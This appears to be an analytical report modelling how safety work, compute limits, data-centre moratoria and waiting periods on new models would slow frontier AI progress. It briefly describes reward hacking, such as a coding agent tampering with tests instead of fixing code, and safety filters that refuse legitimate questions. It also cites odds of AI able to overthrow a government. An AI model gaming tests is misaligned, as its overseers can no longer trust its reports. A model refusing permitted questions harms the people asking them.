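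The research equation from the first section can turn these figures into a rough estimate of lost pace. Research effort there is E^(1−s) × L^s, where E is experimental compute and L is labour. Suppose that the two matter equally, so s is 0.5, and that progress in methods is proportional to effort, so λ is 1. Suppose also that a company moves a tenth of its research staff and a sixth of its experimental compute into safety work. Its effort then falls to

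(5/6)^0.5 × (9/10)^0.5 ≈ 0.87

of what it was. Methods would improve about 13% more slowly at first. If the ECI slowed by the same proportion, it would rise by about 12 points a year instead of 14, which is still rapid and is too small a change to detect in a year of scores.

This estimate is probably high for current practice, since it assumes that OpenAI monitors everything and that Anthropic's transfers come almost entirely from research. Budget growth would also make up for the lost compute, in about two months at OpenAI's rate. The loss would last longer if monitoring took a growing share of compute as models became more dangerous.

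Neither figure includes time lost while work waits for approval or new equipment. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but gave no total. A six-week stop every year, with no progress during it, would cut the average pace from 14 points a year to about 12.4. A three-month stop every year would cut it to about 10.5. Several such stops, each reasonable by itself, could slow progress more than using staff and computing power for safety work.

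### Safety work that also improves models

Some safety work also makes models more useful, so not all the time spent on it is lost to capability. In its 2022 InstructGPT experiment, for example, OpenAI trained models on human judgments of good answers, partly to make the models more truthful and less harmful. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method became a basis of modern chatbots.

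OpenAI now wants to stop its models from reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing the task. The same behavior can lead a coding agent to tamper with a test instead of fixing a program, so correcting it should make the agent more useful to customers as well as safer. OpenAI is also training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. People can hand over longer tasks to a model if they don't have to check every claim it makes about its own work.

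Customers notice poor reliability. One daily user of coding agents, writing in Tech Trenches, went back to Claude Opus 4.5 after finding that Opus 4.6 had stopped following instructions. The newer model's benchmark gains had no value to that user until it worked properly. One person's experience cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows why a company might invest in reliability even without a law requiring it.

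Work on honesty may improve AI more in ordinary use than on the ECI. A benchmark that counts correct answers may give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and a model that stops cheating could score lower on a badly designed test. Progress on the index could therefore appear to slow even as this work makes AI more useful.

Some safety measures benefit developers much less. Constantin reports that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes cite them to promote their own models. A filter that refuses legitimate questions makes a product worse for the people who ask them. The benefits of security work are mixed. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which may prevent costly interruptions later, but securing the computers that hold a model's weights does not make the model more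 capable.

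## How much progress depends on computing power that rules could limit

No government has capped the computing power that its own companies may use to build AI, so forecasts of a cap's effects have to rely on models of how compute affects capability. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues built a model to predict how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They conclude that the horizon's growth would slow by the same proportion as compute growth.

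If they are right, a law that halved the growth of compute would eventually halve the pace of progress, to the floor of 7 ECI points a year. Their conclusion depends on research labour making little difference and returns to compute staying constant.

### From compute to time horizon

In the model, the time horizon, Y, is some function F of effective compute, the product of the quality of methods, A, and training compute, C:

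Y = F(A × C)

Doubling A therefore does as much for the horizon as doubling C. Leaving out research labour reduces the first section's equation for progress in methods to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ sets the returns to it, and a positive β means that a fixed amount of experimenting yields smaller and smaller percentage gains. Methods can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing, and that rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. While compute grows as fast as it has recently, the rate of improvement moves halfway to a new steady level within months.

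If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, E + C, these equations combine into the main result:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (E + C)

Growth here means the rate of change of a quantity's logarithm, which is constant when the quantity doubles at regular intervals. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Inside the bracket, the 1 represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the indirect effect of more experiments.

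Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 (1 + 0.95) gives 0.89, so the time horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 well, when its compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

A forecast also requires γ to stay constant. The authors infer that it was constant from 2019 to 2025, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily in those years. That can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They think a power law that has held across such a wide range will probably continue.

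### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also measured the horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

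They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (an R-squared of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text. The biggest model would then have had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss raised the R-squared to 0.949.

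The points span about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two model families, and the paper doesn't treat them as decisive. The models were also weak by current standards. GPT-4o, a leading model from the same year, had a time horizon of about six minutes when METR retested it. The forecast concerns tasks that take people a month.

### The projection to 2033 and events since

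Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending forecast through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. As a result, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins.

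The slowdown has not begun, judging by how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their spending on computing. After 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, METR reported no sign that compute, data or methods would become a major obstacle over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

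Time horizons have grown much faster than the steady trend the model is based on. METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, but at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, went further. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

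### How long until month-long tasks?

Going from a horizon of H hours to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes log₂(167/H) doublings. Under the model, halving the growth of compute doubles the time each doubling takes. The table assumes that the slowdown takes effect immediately, and counts a working week as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling time | Doublings needed | At current growth | With compute growth halved |
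|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | One month | 4 months | 3.8 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | One month | 3.6 months | 2.1 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | One year | 3.6 months | 5.6 | 20 months | 41 months |

From both starting points, AI would reach month-long tasks around the spring or summer of 2027, roughly two years earlier than Whitfill and colleagues expected without any slowdown. If compute growth halved now, the date would move to about early 2028. The same slowdown would delay year-long tasks by about 20 months, which illustrates why a compute limit delays distant milestones the most.

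The dates are much less certain than the table makes them look. Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At current growth, reaching a month-long horizon would take 20 months starting from 5 hours, but about 5 months starting from 66. That gap is as large as the effect of halving compute growth when the starting point is 12 hours. The newer suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates.

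### What if research needs people as well as chips?

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L:

growth of Y = γ × [growth of C + (λ/β) × ((1 − s) × growth of E + s × growth of L)]

They put s, labour's share in producing new methods, at 0.67 for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With these values, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes little difference because training compute still has its full direct effect and staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute.

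That conclusion holds for human staff. At OpenAI's historical rate of compute growth, about 3.3-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to make up for a halving. No company can hire that quickly, but AI models might provide the equivalent labour. The forecast excludes this case because it is based on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck, so it does not apply if AI research speeds up through software alone.

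Evidence from Anthropic suggests that something besides compute has become more important. Infobae reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted.

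The model can fit this only with an extreme assumption. If compute grew no faster and the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, methods would have to be improving about 37-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. That is at the top of the 95% range that Whitfill and colleagues give for past algorithmic progress. Larger training runs would then account directly for about a quarter of Anthropic's progress, compared with half in the original model. Either methods have improved that fast, or the relationship between compute and capability has changed since 2025.

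Some dispute that compute played so small a part. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

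The compute-only model therefore probably overstates the effect of a limit on a company whose AI already does much of its research. But that AI also runs on chips, so a limit on all of the company's computing power would restrict the AI as well as the experiments. A limit on training alone would not restrict the AI's research work.

### Are the returns to compute constant?

The flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen data might mean that each doubling of compute brings less than the one before. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to an R-squared of 0.972. The delays became much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two, because each further step required more compute than the last. GPT-6 Astra has apparently reached one week before any slowdown began, but diminishing returns could still affect longer tasks.

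The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found might also mislead forecasters about how much compute improves models. Small gains in ability could quickly raise the length of tasks a model can complete from 2 to 30 minutes, and a forecaster who extended that growth to longer tasks would expect too much from each doubling of compute.

Frontier models crossed most of that stretch before the fastest growth began. In Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, growth was still faster above 30 minutes than below it, so the uneven scale does not explain the acceleration.

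A change in how companies use compute might better explain the speedup. Epoch AI found that progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks. While it used a small share of compute, companies could expand it much faster than their total compute by moving chips from other work. As its share became large, this source of growth would run out, and progress would again depend more closely on total compute. If so, a compute limit would have less effect during the shift than after it.

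### Which compute a rule limits

In the original model, about half of progress comes directly from larger training runs and half from better methods, so a cap on the size of training runs has a different effect from a cap on all research compute. The table applies the model to the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year. The calculation assumes that the index rises by a fixed amount each time the time horizon doubles and that β is 1, a value chosen only for illustration.

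| Limit | Points a year at first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Growth of all research compute halves | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Training runs stop growing, but experiments keep growing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All research compute stops growing | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Freezing all research compute eventually slows progress by far the most. With β at 1 and a constant supply of experiments, methods improve by the same absolute amount each year, so their percentage gain shrinks. Progress continues, but its pace falls well below the 7-point floor within a year. Halving the growth of compute slows progress gradually, because methods keep improving at nearly their old rate for a while, and the pace settles at 7 points only after several years.

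Capping the size of training runs would not limit most research compute. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of research compute, following an Epoch AI analysis that found most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. If AI assistance has made better methods contribute more since then, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, progress under such a cap would stay above 7 points a year.

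### Money, chips and power

Growth in computing power seems likely to slow before 2030 even if no government limits it, although nobody can say in which year. If Anthropic's spending on computing, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, kept quadrupling each year, it would reach about $160 billion a quarter in late 2028 and $640 billion a quarter in late 2029. The company's revenue would have to keep growing at a similar rate to pay for this, or investors would have to cover a huge shortfall.

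How much a limit on computing power can slow progress depends on how fast compute would grow without it. A law that limited a company's compute to doubling every year would reduce growth sharply today, but it would change nothing in a year when the company could only afford to double its compute anyway.

Chip supply does not seem to be the tightest constraint at the moment, judging by the growth in Broadcom's shipments. Construction time may matter more. Whitfill and colleagues cite Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argue that compute growth will slow because larger projects have longer lead times. A company has to commit money to a large site well before it knows whether the models trained there will earn it back.

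Electricity demand also rises quickly with scale. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the 100,000 chips that Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra would need 150 megawatts. If training compute quadrupled each year while chips did 40% more calculation per watt, the power needed for the largest run would almost triple annually and reach about 3.5 gigawatts in three years, the output of several large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread a run across several sites, but they still have to find the power.

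### Local bans and moratoria on data centres

Opposition to new data centres is the fastest-growing legal restraint on American computing power, though most of it has little to do with AI safety. Residents object to the centres' electricity and water use, noise and effect on neighbourhoods. By early August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

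At least 76 local governments have tried to restrict or ban new data centres, mostly with success, according to a National League of Cities tracker described in Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. Three have enacted permanent bans: Marshall County in Indiana, Monterey Park in California and St. Charles in Missouri. The tracker is incomplete. It lists at least 10 places in North Carolina, while Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* counts more than 30 there since February. Most pauses in the state last several months to a year.

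Voters support these measures by wide margins. Voters in 13 states were due to decide at least 50 local measures on data centres in 2026. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that they had decided 47 by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Six days after the midterms, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause on data centres until the end of June 2027. Memphis is drafting permanent rules while a temporary pause remains in force.

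New York has gone furthest toward limiting new data centres. In June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, that would cover any site with more than about 13,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Governor Hochul did not sign the bill, but in July she issued a narrower executive order that created the first statewide moratorium, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Legislators in six states have introduced ten similar bills, but Aton found that governors and lawmakers in other states were hesitant to follow New York.

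These measures may have more effect on where companies build than on how much. The United States has about 3,000 counties, so a developer who meets a local pause can often go elsewhere, though fewer places have enough spare power. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argue that the infrastructure will otherwise go to Virginia or overseas. Supporters reply that the spread of pauses across the country shows that data centres are not inevitable. Carolina Journal treats it as unresolved whether local pauses slow construction or merely move it.

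Courts may also limit the restrictions. According to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a permanent local ban would almost certainly fail in court because it would exclude a lawful use of land. Temporary pauses have a better chance, but developers can argue that a local government lacked the authority to impose one, broke its own procedures or had too little evidence. Few courts have ruled on these points. Mondaq reports that several places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria after developers sued.

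Under the compute model, progress would remain rapid even with widespread delays. If local opposition stretched each fourfold increase in compute from 12 months to 15, the pace would eventually fall to about 11 points a year. Opposition would have to double the time each increase takes throughout the industry to bring the pace down to 7.

A national halt on data centre construction could limit the growth of American computing power. In March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. Growth would not stop at once, because companies could still put newer chips into existing buildings. Once those buildings were full, growth would depend mainly on more efficient chips and on sites abroad.

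### Compute overhang

A rule that stops training without stopping the supply of chips or research on methods can create a compute overhang. The jump in capabilities when the pause ends may cancel some or all of the delay.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause leaves running. Suppose that a pause on new frontier models lasts two years, after which progress continues for two years at its old rate of 14 points a year. The compute model gives these results:

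| What continues during the pause | Jump when it ends | Average pace over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute and research on methods | 28 points | 14 points a year |
| Growth of compute only | About 14 points, then catching up | 10.5 to 14 points a year |
| Neither | None | 7 points a year |

If computing power keeps growing and research continues during the pause, the pause has no lasting effect on the frontier. If only computing power keeps growing, the new chips allow larger training runs as soon as the pause ends, and methods catch up as researchers resume experiments with far more computing power than before. If the pause holds back both, the frontier stays two years behind permanently.

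Investors might buy far fewer chips if companies could not sell better models, which would weaken the overhang argument. But demand for existing models could keep growing, and most of the chips that serve them can also train new ones. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70% of computing power for customers would therefore permit a large overhang unless companies bought inference-only chips.

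Engineers might also struggle to use the accumulated capacity all at once. They normally learn how to train larger AI models from each generation, and a run 16 times the size of the last could fail for reasons that smaller runs would have revealed. Catching up might then take several rounds of training. In the model, a pause never puts the frontier ahead of where it would have been without one, so an overhang can at most cancel the delay. Even then, the years before the jump would still be available for safety work.

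Governments could also control how a pause ends. Plan A's rising capability ceiling and Pachocki's successive limits would both let developers use the built-up capacity in steps. If regulators allowed no more than 14 points a year after a two-year pause, the four-year average would be at most 7 points a year, even with a large overhang. The overhang would then matter only if a company broke the rules or the government suddenly abandoned them.

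A company gains little extra computing power during a short delay. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 17% in six weeks. If the chips arrive on schedule, Anthropic could use that extra capacity when its postponed pretraining run starts in January, which would recover part of the lost time.

Limits on data centre construction are less likely than pauses on training to lead to a jump in capability, because computing capacity never accumulates. But methods can still improve. With β at 1 and compute frozen for two years, research would make each existing chip about 3.5 times as productive in training. Companies would use those gains as they came, so capability would rise slowly during the freeze. When construction resumed, growth would depend on how quickly companies could build new sites.

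## Whether AI that helps build AI would outrun the rules

Frontier companies use their models to build better models, which speed up research further. If this feedback loop became strong enough, AI could advance a long way while regulators were still examining the previous model. Progress at Anthropic, the one company that outsiders have studied closely, has roughly doubled in pace, probably mostly because of AI assistance. Researchers disagree about how much stronger the loop will become, and the effect of a waiting period depends largely on who is right.

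### When the loop speeds itself up

AI assistance can make research faster without starting a runaway acceleration. For that, each improvement has to make the next one arrive sooner, even though ideas become harder to find. The research equation from the first section gives the condition. Suppose that experimental compute is fixed, that AI does nearly all the research labour, and that this labour grows by k% whenever methods improve by 1%. Then

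growth of A ∝ A^(k × s × λ − β)

Progress in methods speeds up if the exponent is positive and slows down if it is negative. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI (0.67 for s and 0.95 for λ/β), the exponent is positive only if k is above about 1.6.

Nobody has measured k, but it is probably at least 1, because a method that halves the computing power a model needs lets a company run about twice as many copies. k would be higher if the copies were also better researchers. Both outcomes are therefore possible. The values for s and λ/β also come from years when people did nearly all the research.

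### Code written by Claude

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Outlook Business. One employee had not written any code by hand for five months.

More code does not mean proportionally more research. Suppose a project takes ten days, half spent writing code and half spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If Claude wrote the code instantly, the project would still take five days, so the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would merge at most twice as much code. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses this kind of bottleneck in an analysis of Anthropic's figure, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

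Faster projects alone could explain an eightfold increase only if coding had filled at least seven-eighths of the original working time. It seems more likely that AI has shortened other parts of the work too, or that engineers now merge code they would not have bothered to write before, such as extra tests and internal tools.

Even eight times as much research labour would not make progress eight times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute stays the same, research effort rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. AI assistance also does nothing to speed up the growth of training runs, which supplies about half of progress in the compute model. The overall pace then becomes

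(1 + 2.8) / 2 ≈ 1.9

times what it was. METR's estimate for Anthropic's capability index is also 1.9, but the match is partly luck. The equal weights are an assumption, and eight times the code is probably much less than eight times the labour.

### Trials and surveys

Controlled trials show smaller effects than code counts, but they are out of date. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on tasks. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with late-2025 tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval that also included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most had dropped out.

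In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as a company-wide gain.

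METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on this kind of evidence. It reviewed the research section of the company's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, objecting to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the report had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

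Direct comparisons of models with researchers are more informative, although they cover only a few tasks. Fist and Khan describe one in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. With five to seven days each, the models improved performance by 97% and the researchers by 23%. This project was easier for AI than deciding what a laboratory should work on next, because it had a score to improve.

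### The acceleration inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI helping to build AI is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, because it measures the pace of the whole company. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of code and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. They found that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and seldom contributes fully autonomously, though there were signs that this would soon change.

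Estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. Zvi notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put it at 1.5 times or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9 times after adding newer internal models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The answer depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when the Mythos models appeared and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

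New training methods can speed up progress even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did this. But those models appeared in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they do not explain why Anthropic's pace doubled afterwards. Another such discovery could still look much like a feedback loop in a few months of benchmark scores.

METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further and that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown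 Calls* (2026), he defends the removal of key evidence from the public report, saying that it was commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

### Can the loop run on a fixed supply of chips?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a runaway loop is possible but unlikely soon. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November 2026 on the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil traces their disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which a company has a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI uses both more efficiently and produces still better AI, and the gains continue through many factors of ten before they run out. The company might then make ten years of progress in six months.

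Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support more. His median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects near-term progress, with AI beating any game on the Steam store in 2027 and controlling robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His forecast has moved since a 2025 interview with Patel, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that artificial general intelligence was three decades away.

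Kokotajlo puts the chance of a software-only singularity above 50%. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, but he expects automated researchers to remove such weaknesses fairly quickly.

Others give similar or somewhat lower odds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

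One argument that AI could speed up its own development is that AI research is unusually easy to score. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that a laboratory can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. AI has improved fastest where it has clear scores to aim for. Cindy Wu, a critic, replies that most of the work is turning vague goals into scores that models cannot cheat on, and building the data and training environments to go with them.

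Patel answers that machine learning researchers already do this work without expertise in other fields. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. AI could plausibly learn to filter data and generate synthetic text. But the study needed tens of thousands of dollars of computing, perhaps $100,000, because comparing two datasets requires training models on them. An automated researcher would face the same cost for every idea it tested.

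In the essay that Outlook Business describes, Anthropic leaders Clark and Favaro suggest that chip production, power grids and the connections between chips may now limit progress more than intelligence does.

METR's study cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. Nobody has observed a frontier laboratory with thousands of AI researchers and no new chips. If Erdil is right, a compute limit would greatly slow even a company that had automated its research, whereas if Kokotajlo is right, the company could keep improving its models quickly.

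### What a waiting period does to the loop

A waiting period acts on the loop directly, because it keeps the newest model out of the research that produces the next one. A simple model, made for this report, gives a rough idea of the effect. Let W be the work needed for one new generation, measured in days of research without AI. The previous model speeds that work up by a factor of s₀ and the new one by s₁. If researchers must wait w days before using the new model, they complete s₀ × w days' worth of work in the meantime and do the rest at the higher speed. The generation then takes

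w + (W − s₀w) / s₁ = W/s₁ + w(1 − s₀/s₁) days

If the older model is fast enough to finish the work during the wait, the generation takes W/s₀ days instead.

The rule therefore delays progress by less than w days per generation. The delay is zero if the new model is no better for research than the old one, and half a day for each day of waiting if it is twice as good.

The table uses assumed speed-ups, with W fixed at 240 days and s₀ at 1.5. The 75-day figure is the middle of Amodei's proposed range. The figures in brackets assume that the 120-day cycle matches the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year and that every generation brings the same gain.

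| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 days (14 points a year) | 123.5 days (13.6) | 139 days (12) |
| 6 | 40 days (42 points a year) | 50.5 days (33) | 96 days (17) |

With a modest loop, waiting 14 days slows progress by about 3%, and waiting 75 days slows it by about 13%. With a strong loop, the same waits slow it by 21% and 58%. A waiting period therefore slows progress only a little now, but would slow it much more if AI became a far better researcher. Progress stays rapid in every case, though. Even with a 75-day wait, AI improves faster with the strong loop than it does with the modest loop and no rule.

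The strong loop may be unrealistic, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to train each model. If Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train, a laboratory producing a new generation every 40 days would have to overlap runs of that size or get most of its gains from shorter stages such as reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's recent schedule suggests short cycles are possible. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, about one every month or two. If each counted as a new frontier model, a 75-day wait would often leave researchers one or two models behind.

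### Is 14 days trivial?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's commitment is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic, partly because it assumes that research makes no progress during the waits.

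Research continues during the waits, so the delay would be even shorter. Suppose each model's research speedup is a third larger than the previous model's, starting with the table's values of 1.5 and 2. Without a rule, six generations would take about 395 days. A 14-day wait would add 21 days in total, a quarter of Häggström's figure, and a 75-day wait would add about 103.

More detailed forecasts using the AI Futures Project's model also give short delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far different waits would push back two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

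| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Both forecasts rely on the same project's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even so, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds only about a third of the extra year that Amodei wants as a minimum. The rest would have to come from Amodei's capability thresholds or from a wait of more than 90 days.

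Lifland nevertheless calls the 14-day commitment "non-negligible" and thinks practising the technique is useful. He estimates that it matters more than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining. In the model, that delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

Häggström is right that 14 days is trivial at the loop's current strength. He likens Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, or about 6%. The simple model gives about half that for a modest loop. For a strong loop it gives 21%, which is a real slowdown but would not satisfy someone who wants development to stop. Häggström also wants Anthropic to act alone, whereas Amodei wants the longer wait to bind every frontier company.

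A waiting period is partly like a control rod, which slows a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons that would otherwise split more atoms and release more neutrons. The waiting period similarly delays the point at which a new model can speed up work on its successor. In the table's example, if researchers had to wait 75 days to use a new model, the cycle could not be shorter than that, even with a model that did research instantly.

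However, a fixed waiting period cannot stop the loop the way control rods can stop a reaction, because each model eventually becomes available and speeds up the research done during later waits. In the six-generation example, the time per generation still falls from 139 days to 44 with a 75-day wait, compared with 120 to 28 without it. A regulator would have to keep lengthening the wait to hold the pace steady. Amodei's proposal would let an agency do this, but the agency would need to notice the acceleration in time.

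### Safety research and checking internal use

The exemption for safety work in Anthropic's rule gives safety researchers a head start with the best model, which is a benefit even if total progress hardly slows. It also leaves a gap in the rule, because some safety work makes models more capable.

The exemption's effect depends on how much capability research is done under it. In the simple model, if 30% of that research used the new model under the exemption, the delay caused by the wait would fall by 30%. With the strong loop and a 75-day wait, the delay per generation would drop from 56 days to 39. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

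Companies could also avoid the rule by improving a model in many small steps. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so small steps might never trigger a wait. If the rule covered every step, researchers would always work with a model at least w days old, which is close to what Lifland assumes.

When the wait begins also matters. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but a company may need some of that time to test a model before giving it to staff. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has already pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. If testing would have taken two weeks anyway, the 14-day rule adds no delay.

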